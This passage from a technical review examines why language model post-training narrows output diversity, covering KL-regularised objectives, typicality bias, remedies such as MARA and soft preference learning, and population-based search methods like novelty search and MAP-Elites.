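These shares depend on the measure. Compared by structure, the Think models' correct HumanEval programs were quite uniform, which a text embedding can miss. The maths figures cover only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became less varied.

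Diversity among correct answers is useful because majority voting over several attempts works better when the attempts vary. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning each solved about 49 per cent on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much diversity among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

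### Narrowness before preference training

Other studies also find most of the narrowing at or before SFT. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 100 open-ended prompts. After SFT, the average similarity of a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it only modestly.

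They then asked whether SFT creates the narrowness or brings out something the base model already has. They fine-tuned a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, and none of these favourites appeared in its training metaphors.

Adding a single training example with the favourite comparison for a topic raised that comparison's share to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. One example of an implausible comparison, such as time being a sandwich, had no such effect, although five to seven copies did. SFT can therefore introduce a new favourite, but this takes more repetition than strengthening an existing one.

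Fortier and colleagues also found that certain prompts make base models converge much as fine-tuned models do. This complicates the percentages for Olmo 3, because how much diversity a base model has to lose depends on the prompt. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) still found that base models covered the widest range of topics, and that larger post-trained models covered fewer than smaller ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared continuations of Reddit conversations and found that every base model tested was more varied than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

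One-word answers avoid most of the problems of measuring similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, across 96 categories, with eight tries per model. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees, and when models were asked simply to pick a word, 46 per cent of answers were "serendipity".

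The most popular answer had an average share of 63 per cent. If models chose among the observed answers in proportion to how common the words are, that share would average 12 per cent, so word frequency does not explain the concentration. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the largest shift towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little.

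### Different models, similar answers

Different models often give similar answers, so users may gain little variety by switching between them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended prompts and 50 answers from each of 25 models. The average similarity among a model's own answers was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model-prompt pairs. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

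As a baseline, the study used randomly paired answers, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too weak. Random pairs usually answer unrelated prompts, so any answers to the same prompt, including those written by people, would look similar by comparison.

They built a stricter baseline from the original answers by pairing responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with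 unrelated prompts suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent used a river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving. A newer set of 15 models used a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. The remaining answers from both groups of models were spread across many rarer comparisons.

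Much of that tail comes from answers that list several metaphors. Among the 617 newer answers that used a single metaphor, 85 per cent compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.9. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

Rewording the prompt made the alternatives more common. Averaged over the 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent with the most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly and more answers could not be classified.

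*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which neither of the other two studies did. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, 23 open-weight models and about three human answers per prompt.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

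Answers from two different models are therefore more alike than answers from two people, but less alike than two answers from the same model. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between a single model and people, but the paper does not report this check for pairs of different models.

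Parikh reached a similar result without embeddings or long texts. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with data on human answers. These comparisons with people show that models' output is less varied, but they don't show that preference training caused the difference, because the models had also been through pretraining and SFT.

### Collapse onto one viewpoint or one solution

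Two studies from October 2026 changed the training directly and measured the effects. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, always favouring the same side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

All three methods produced "default collapse", in which the model increasingly took the trained side when the prompt asked for neither. With SFT, the model took that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect also appeared on topics absent from training and in answers the model wrote in its own words.

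The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. This decline was larger with more training and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty. In the summarisation results, by contrast, a stronger penalty reduced diversity, although the two studies measured different things.

Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested viewpoint. Training it further on only that recognition task restored much of its ability to switch sides, but its default answers stayed mostly one-sided. A narrow set of default answers therefore does not prove that a model has lost the alternatives. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what preference training can do but does not measure how much it has narrowed the models people use.

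d'Aliberti and colleagues studied verifiable rewards with a benchmark called ModeBench. Each of its problems has several correct solutions, such as different valid colourings of a graph, and a program identifies which one a model has found. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations, its correct answers became more concentrated. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, this fell to as few as 22.

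Every correct solution in these tasks earns the same reward, so a policy that settles on one has not missed a better one. This is mode collapse without premature convergence. The collapse also shows that the 93 per cent figure for RL-Zero does not mean verifiable rewards preserve diversity in general. That figure covers the meanings of all answers, right or wrong, whereas ModeBench counts different solutions among the correct ones.

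Leading commercial models also kept returning to a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it found only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On the Python problems, it found less than 2 per cent of the possible solutions, even with 512 attempts per problem. These tests did not include earlier checkpoints, so they don't show which training stage caused this.

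### Models can also be too diverse

High diversity is not always a sign of quality. In the multilingual study, some of the smallest models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque, but Davey and colleagues found that these models were producing incoherent text.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures both too little and too much diversity with a collision ratio. For surveys, this is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the same probability for people. For programs, the average similarity of two solutions replaces the probability of a match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

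Of the four instruction-tuned models tested, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. The researchers also proved that the gap between the model's and people's collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(people ‖ model). SFT on human answers reduces this divergence, so with enough data and a good fit, the model's diversity must approach the human level. SFT therefore doesn't always reduce a model's diversity. The Think models may have lost so much diversity because they learned to imitate the answers of only two other models.

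## Is the lost diversity a trap, or what the objective asks for?

The main alternative to a trap is that the objective itself favours a narrow policy. Some researchers instead blame the way training reinforces answers that are already common, or the tastes of the people who compare the answers. Any of these could reduce diversity even if the learned reward had only one peak.

### The policy that maximises the objective

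The KL-penalised objective has exactly one maximum, the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). Raising the objective therefore moves the policy closer to the target.

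Z cancels when one compares two answers:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 more, a gap that barely sways raters.

| β | Ratio of A to B in the target | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about 3 × 10^43 | practically 100% |

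GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value.

When the better answer is the rarer one, β determines which of the two the trained policy favours. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 1 and 0.75, and the reference model gave the lower-scoring answer 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the lower-scoring answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10.

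Language models probably stop well short of this optimum. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the learned rewards of two sampled answers typically differed by about 0.8 to 1.1. With a gap of 0.8 and β = 0.05, the target would make the better of two otherwise equally likely answers almost nine million times as likely as the other, and few trained models are that narrow.

The formula still describes training that stops early, at least in an idealised case. Under the replicator equation, a policy that starts at the reference model and trains for time t without a penalty ends up proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)). This is the exact optimum of the penalised objective with β = 1/t, so training longer narrows the policy in the same way as weakening the penalty.

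### Why ties are different

If two answers earn the same reward, their exponential factors cancel, and the ratio of their target probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another. The target keeps that ratio for every value of β, so lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more common relative to the other.

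The formula thus explains why training fails to spread probability over equally good answers, but not why training concentrates probability on fewer of them. D'Aliberti and colleagues found this concentration on ModeBench, where all correct solutions earn the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simple task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Most runs earned nearly the full reward. Across several seeds and values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

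The paper doesn't report how strongly the base model favoured 1, so some of the concentration may have been there from the start. But if two answers earn equal reward, the target favours the one the base model favoured, so it cannot explain the runs that ended on 2. Early commitment to whichever number the policy happened to sample can explain those runs.

Sinha and colleagues blame the lost diversity on maximising expected reward itself. The ordinary gradient changes the parameters of common answers faster, so the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more likely relative to the other. They conclude that probability ratios grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, regardless of exploration or regularisation.

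The mechanism is real, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a policy with one parameter per answer initially gives one correct answer 20 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent, and a wrong answer the remaining 70 per cent. With exact gradients and no penalty, the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities changes as follows.

| Share of answers that are correct | Ratio of the two correct answers |
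|---|---|
| 30% | 2 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 43 |

The ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because a correct answer's lead over the average reward shrinks as wrong answers disappear. With a KL penalty, the objective has only one maximum, where the ratio is still 2, so exact training would eventually return to that ratio. This effect is weak when β is small, and training may stop long before that happens.

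An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the effect with sampled answers. An agent on a grid could finish at either of two places with equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and seven to the second. If all 42 paths were equally likely, the agent would finish at the first 83 per cent of the time. It found both places early in training, yet ended up at the first almost 100 per cent of the time, even with a bonus for randomness.

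### Changing the reward to keep good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a reward that makes the target itself diverse. Their method is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good answers and picks an anchor z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

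Other answers keep their original rewards. In the target formula, the added term cancels the reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. This term can be small. If the anchor is 15 times as likely as another good answer and β is 0.01, the term for the rarer answer is only 0.01 · ln 15, or about 0.027.

In practice, the method chooses the anchor from the answers sampled in each batch, so it cannot reward a good answer that the policy never produces. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

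The researchers also tried MARA with a learned reward, training Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. They compared MARA with RLOO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also rates each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. A second reward model scored answers to held-out prompts.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Kinds of answer in ten tries | Embedding distance |
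|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gain in variety is modest. The standard errors for the number of kinds are about 0.25, and ordinary training had hardly reduced that number. Ordinary training did reduce embedding distance, and MARA did not restore it. MARA's gains in drug discovery were also modest. It raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task but did not consistently increase structural variety.

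Sinha and colleagues change the reward in another way, called inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This cancels the advantage of being common, and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They estimate the probabilities by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples, and put a floor on the estimates to keep rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

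They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where a language model should find every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses each trained model found, averaged over five seeds. FlowRL is an existing method that trains a model to match a distribution based on reward.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
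| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method because each has a finite list of outcomes that a program can tell apart. If the answers were free text, all 16 in a group might be worded differently. Each would then have an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling would multiply every reward by the same number. To use the method on free text, someone would first have to decide which answers count as the same outcome.

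Learned rewards pose a further problem because they have no natural zero. If two answers score 1 and 0.5, the target split is 67 to 33, but adding 10 to both scores changes it to 51 to 49. Using exp(r) as the reward would avoid this, because adding a constant to r would multiply every reward by the same factor and leave the split unchanged. The target probabilities would then be proportional to exp(r). For two answers, these match the shares of raters that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts will prefer each one.

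### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The usual KL penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers, so it grows without limit if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model gives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to reverse KL, which it describes as reinforcing the first high-reward solution found. It uses an approximation of forward KL instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also argue that researchers have neglected this choice.

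GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the familiar contrast between the two directions holds mainly for models too simple to match the target. With a forward penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so changing direction doesn't help with ties.

When rewards are unequal, however, the direction of the penalty can matter a lot. Suppose the only answers are the two equally likely ones whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward answer becomes 20 times as likely as the other under the forward penalty, and 22,000 times as likely under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.05, the ratios are 4.2 and 7.4.

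*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why a model that cannot represent the target may collapse. Suppose a network can represent a varied policy that is correct 98 per cent of the time, with a divergence of 1 from the reference model, and a narrow policy that is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, with a divergence of 4. At β = 0.01, the varied policy scores 0.970 on the objective and the narrow one 0.959. At β = 0.001, the narrow policy scores higher, with 0.995 against 0.979. A policy that was both varied and always correct would avoid this trade-off, but the network might not be able to represent one.

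### How small majorities become near-certainties

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same optimum in terms of votes. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). With an even-handed reference model, the ratio of A to B in the target is therefore

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

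An 80 to 20 majority has odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the target raises those odds to the tenth power, so the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

They point out that the KL penalty combines two functions. It rewards entropy, which keeps the policy varied, and it penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy its own weight α and keeps β for the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

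π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary training. With α = 1 and a reference model that gives both options equal probability, an 80 to 20 split stays 80 to 20. Setting α above β also reduces the reference model's imbalance, which ordinary training preserves when rewards tie. With tied rewards and α twice β, a 15 to 1 ratio in the reference model becomes about 4 to 1.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B with this method and with DPO, then varied the sampling temperature of the DPO model, which is the usual way to make a model less predictable. The method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than varying the temperature did, on all nine combinations of measures. On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts each, it beat DPO by 10 per cent, but DPO remained best on easy and medium problems.

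Increasing diversity eventually reduced quality, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1. One likely reason is that some disagreement between raters is error. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one of the training datasets, and Slocum and colleagues think much of this is noise. Amplifying the majority cancels those mistakes, as a vote would, but it does harm when the minority wanted something different.

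### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the comparisons themselves. Psychologists have found that people like familiar, easily processed material, so raters may prefer conventional text even when it is no better. The researchers model the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus of a · log π_ref(y), where a measures this typicality bias. (They call it α.) The best policy is then proportional to

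π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When a is positive, the exponent is above 1, so training widens the reference model's imbalance among equally good answers. Unbiased rewards would leave that imbalance unchanged.

To estimate a, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

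In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so the bias also appears in judgements made by a model.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Typical answers might be clearer or better organised, and some of the estimated bias may reflect that. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

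The size of the effect on training is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated a = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which turns a ratio of 2 into more than 100. For answers of 100 tokens, however, a per-token bias of 0.57 is only 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale, so the exponent is 1.06 and the ratio rises to just 2.1. Even at β = 0.01, it rises only to 3. Diversity would narrow more for short answers such as jokes.

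More data would not remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because such a reward accurately reflects what raters like.

The researchers' remedy changes the prompt and leaves training alone. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. The alternatives were therefore still in the model, but this doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the loss of diversity, because a model narrowed for any other reason might also keep its alternatives.

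### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about repeated and altered training runs. The last column gives the evidence from preference training so far.

| Test | Trap at a lower peak | Early commitment | Narrow target | Biased data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same starting model | Same answers, unless the start is near a boundary between peaks | Different answers | Same answers | Same answers | Similar scores; outputs empty |
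| Final reward | Below the best available | Below the best, unless answers tie | As high as the penalty allows | High, partly because answers are typical | Nearly empty |
| Restarts from other policies | Some score higher | Some score higher, even from the same start | No gain | No gain | Empty |
| Separately trained models | Alike if they start alike | Alike only in shared early favourites | Alike if their rewards are alike | Alike if raters share tastes | Alike, cause unclear |
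| Changed objective | Little recovery, unless it removes the dip | Some recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Partial recovery |

No published study appears to have repeated a language model's preference training over many seeds and compared the final rewards and the answers. Most of the evidence comes from two or three seeds and includes only scores.

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator trained on PickScore, a reward learned from human preferences. Across three seeds, the final reward averaged 23.56 with a standard deviation of 0.015. *CaveBench* (2026) reports results for a language model trained with two preference methods, SimPO and KTO, using two seeds for each. Both SimPO runs answered 57.2 per cent of the test questions correctly. The KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3 per cent, and differed by 6.5 points on one group of 200 questions.

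Scores also vary little between runs when training uses other rewards. Three runs in *MLToolBench* (2026) succeeded on 46.8 to 48.8 per cent of tasks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was at most half a percentage point for a large coding model, and the runs failed in similar ways. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that the reward curves of stable runs were nearly indistinguishable.

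These results are evidence against any form of early commitment that often leaves a run with a much worse score. The runs could still be trapped, because runs that start from the same model can all climb the same lower peak. Similar scores also don't imply similar behaviour. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one behavioural measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same accuracy reward. The runs that ended on 1 or 2 also earned nearly the same reward.

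We can say a run's final reward is too low only if we know that a higher one is achievable. In the chat experiment, MARA's policy was more varied than RLOO's but had a slightly lower training reward, so the result gives no evidence that ordinary training missed higher-scoring answers.

Drug discovery provides stronger evidence of missed solutions, though this evidence doesn't come from human preferences. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report that a standard method, REINVENT, found about one molecule with a reward above 0.8 in 5,000 evaluations, while inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But their REINVENT baseline may have been unusually weak. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name, it found 100 such molecules in 1,427 evaluations.

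Separately trained models give similar answers, as the earlier comparisons with people showed. A narrow target can produce this similarity even when the starting models differ. Suppose one company's reference model favours answer B by 3 to 1, another's favours A by 3 to 1, and both reward models score A 0.1 higher than B. At β = 0.01, the two targets favour A by about 7,000 to 1 and 66,000 to 1, so both models would give A almost every time.

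Shared training text and imitation data could also make models alike, and in Olmo 3 most of the narrowing came before any reward. Other models may lose diversity at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After that training, the answers to 40 to 79 per cent of questions in a test of truthfulness all had the same meaning, though for factual questions this may be an improvement.

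Changing the objective restored some diversity in all three methods above, which is hard to explain if the loss came only from getting stuck on a lower peak. The test is less useful for telling the other explanations apart. MARA gives every answer above its threshold the same target probability, so it would correct a narrow target but would also mask a bias towards typical text. It also keeps rare answers from disappearing, which protects against early commitment. A diverse target is not always enough, since FlowRL aims for one and did no better than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks.

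The simplest change to the objective is a different β. In the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced diversity, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. A similar pattern in training with verifiable rewards motivated *SAGE*, a reinforcement learning method unrelated to the prompt search of the same name. Earlier attempts to weaken or replace the penalty often widened the range of problems a model could solve in many tries, but with some loss of stability or first-try accuracy. The exact optimum is therefore an unreliable guide to how diverse a model will be when training stops.

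## Do populations find better or more varied answers?

Changing the reward or the penalty alters what training aims for. A population of candidates, as in evolutionary computing, changes the search instead.

### What a population adds to a single climb

The simplest advantage of a population is that it can search from many starting points. In *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens*, Ely, Koh and colleagues (2023) simulated an NK landscape with ten features and K = 9, on which a greedy walk reaches the global peak from only 1.37 per cent of starting points. If 100 climbers start at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one reaches it. Restarting a single climber at random 100 times would do equally well, and the advantage disappears if all the members start in the same basin, as copies of one reference model would.

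Recombination, which builds new candidates from parts of existing ones, can find better answers than separate climbs. The earlier reward adds up ten independent pairs of features, each scored 3, 2, 1 or 4. A random uphill walk has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the global peak, so the chance that any of ten walks reaches it is about 1 per cent. But there is a 99 per cent chance that every pair has its best setting in at least one of the ten final answers. A search that copies one pair at a time into a chosen answer, and keeps the improvements, can assemble the best answer from these in at most 90 trials.

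This works because each pair moves as a unit and does not interact with the others. In a House-of-Cards landscape, a mixture of two good answers is on average no better than a random answer.

Populations can also cross valleys, either because low-scoring intermediates survive by chance, which biologists call drift, or because one candidate makes several changes at once. In Ely and colleagues' simulations, 100 strings of ten yes/no features undergo an average of one random flip each per round. If all 100 sit on the same peak, the expected number that make a particular set of k flips and no others is about 37/10^k per round. Finding a higher peak two flips away therefore takes about three rounds on average, while finding one four flips away takes about 270.

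### How selection removes variety

Strong selection quickly destroys the variety that recombination needs. In Ely and colleagues' procedure, the ten highest-scoring strings each leave ten copies. If all 100 strings start out different and there is no mutation, the best string has ten copies after one round. Those copies take all ten places in the next selection, so the whole population is identical after two rounds, even if other strings scored almost as high.

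An island model delays this takeover by dividing the population into groups that select and copy separately. Each island occasionally sends a copy of its best member to another island, where it competes with the members already there. Suppose there are ten islands of ten strings, and each island keeps only its best string every round. The table shows how long the best string takes to replace all the others.

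| Arrangement of 100 strings | Rounds until takeover |
|---|---|
| One population, top 10 survive | 2 |
| One population, top 50 survive | 7 |
| Ten islands, each sends to all others every 20 rounds | about 20 |
| Ten islands in a ring, each sends to the next every 20 rounds | about 180 |

Between exchanges, each island has time to improve its strings toward its own local optimum. When strings are exchanged, one that took an early lead must compete with the best strings from other islands, rather than with strings that have barely begun to improve. The drawback is that an island of ten strings produces new variants only a tenth as fast as a population of 100. Without any exchange, the islands are ten small independent searches.

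### When slower communication helps a group

Researchers who study teamwork have simulated the same trade-off on NK landscapes, using groups whose members copy one another's solutions. Lazer and Friedman (2007) found that groups ended with better solutions when members saw only their near neighbours than when everyone saw everyone. Mason and Watts later found the opposite in an experiment with people.

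In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed that the copying rule can explain the conflict. They simulated groups of 100 on landscapes with 15 features and K = 7. In each of 200 rounds, every member looked at three or nine others and considered either the best solution among them or the most common one. Members adopted that solution if it beat their own. Otherwise they flipped one feature and kept the change if it helped.

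Groups whose members copied the best solution did better early on but soon converged on one local peak. Groups that copied the most common of three solutions explored for longer and ended with better solutions. They also did better than groups whose members never copied, because good solutions could still spread. Sparse networks performed best when members copied the best solution, and dense networks performed best when members copied the most common one. On landscapes with a single peak, groups found it under every rule that included individual search, and copying the best solution was fastest.

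This explains Mason and Watts's result if the people in their experiment tended to follow the majority, which their data suggest but do not establish. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation. In its model, each of 16 members can see some distant solutions that others cannot. A member can copy a neighbour's solution, or collaborate by asking the neighbour what improvements it sees from the member's current solution. Sparse networks did better when members mostly copied, and dense ones when they mostly collaborated. Collaboration lets members reach more solutions from their current one, so some local peaks stop being peaks.

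On the rugged landscape, fully connected groups whose members only copied each other had a worse best solution but a better average than members working alone. The best solution matters most in a search for one good program or proof, while the average matters more for a chatbot because users see all its answers.

Copying the best does less harm if members also keep trying new solutions. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained an agent to find its own copying rule in fully connected groups of 100, with the same N and K as Barkoczi and Galesic. The agent learned to copy the best of three other members if that member scored higher than it did, and otherwise to search at random. Its average payoff was 83.0. The best of 12 fixed rules, which worked in nearly the same way, averaged 77.5.

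Counting rounds can hide how much work a group does. *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015) measured the total computation needed to find the global peak. Copying reduced it considerably in small groups, even on very rugged landscapes, and there was a best group size. *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (2015) found that small groups generally did better when some members had many connections, so sparse communication does not always reduce the computation a search needs.

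People can also do better in sparse networks than in dense ones. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* used a data science competition as an experiment, and groups with sparse networks found better solutions in every trial.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue from many such models in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that anything that prolongs variety improves the group's final solution but delays it. The main exceptions are problems simple enough to solve by trial and error and groups whose members have conflicting incentives. Their closest example to islands with migration is a game about combining ingredients into potions, in which small groups in occasional contact could beat a population that shared everything immediately.

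### Rewarding novelty

Islands protect variety indirectly, whereas novelty search selects for it. Ely and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Mutate the strings in the population.
2. For each string, find its ten nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier strings.
3. Score the string by its average distance from those neighbours, ignoring its fitness.
4. Keep the ten highest-scoring strings, add to the archive and repeat.

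The researchers compared novelty search with ordinary selection for fitness and with a hybrid that gave fitness and novelty equal weight. Each method had the same budget of 100 strings and up to 100 rounds. On NK landscapes with ten features, populations selected for fitness often got stuck as K increased, and novelty search found the global peak only by chance. The hybrid found the peak on all the landscapes, but needed more rounds on the rugged ones.

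These landscapes have only 1,024 candidates, however, so scoring each one once would take fewer evaluations than 100 rounds of 100 strings, which use up to 10,000. A landscape of 160,000 protein variants was a harder test. The hybrid found the global peak there in under 25 rounds on average, or fewer than 2,500 evaluations, while novelty search never found it and fitness selection found it only a few times.

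Greedy restarts would need many more evaluations on that landscape. Only 0.36 per cent of starting points lead to the global peak, so a search would need about 280 starts on average. Each step requires scoring 76 neighbours, so the search would take at least 21,000 evaluations.

### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of good candidates that differ in chosen traits. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible trait values into a grid of cells and stores one candidate per cell. In each round it mutates or combines some of the stored candidates, then measures the score and traits of each result. A new candidate enters the cell that matches its traits if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

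The original table of eight answers shows why this can cross a valley. Suppose the grid has four cells, one for each combination of tone and content, and the search starts with the casual, plain, long answer, which scores 2. Making it formal lowers the score to 1, but the search keeps the new answer because its cell was empty. Making that answer technical raises the score to 3, and shortening it gives the global peak at 4. The search also keeps the best casual, plain answer, which scores 3.

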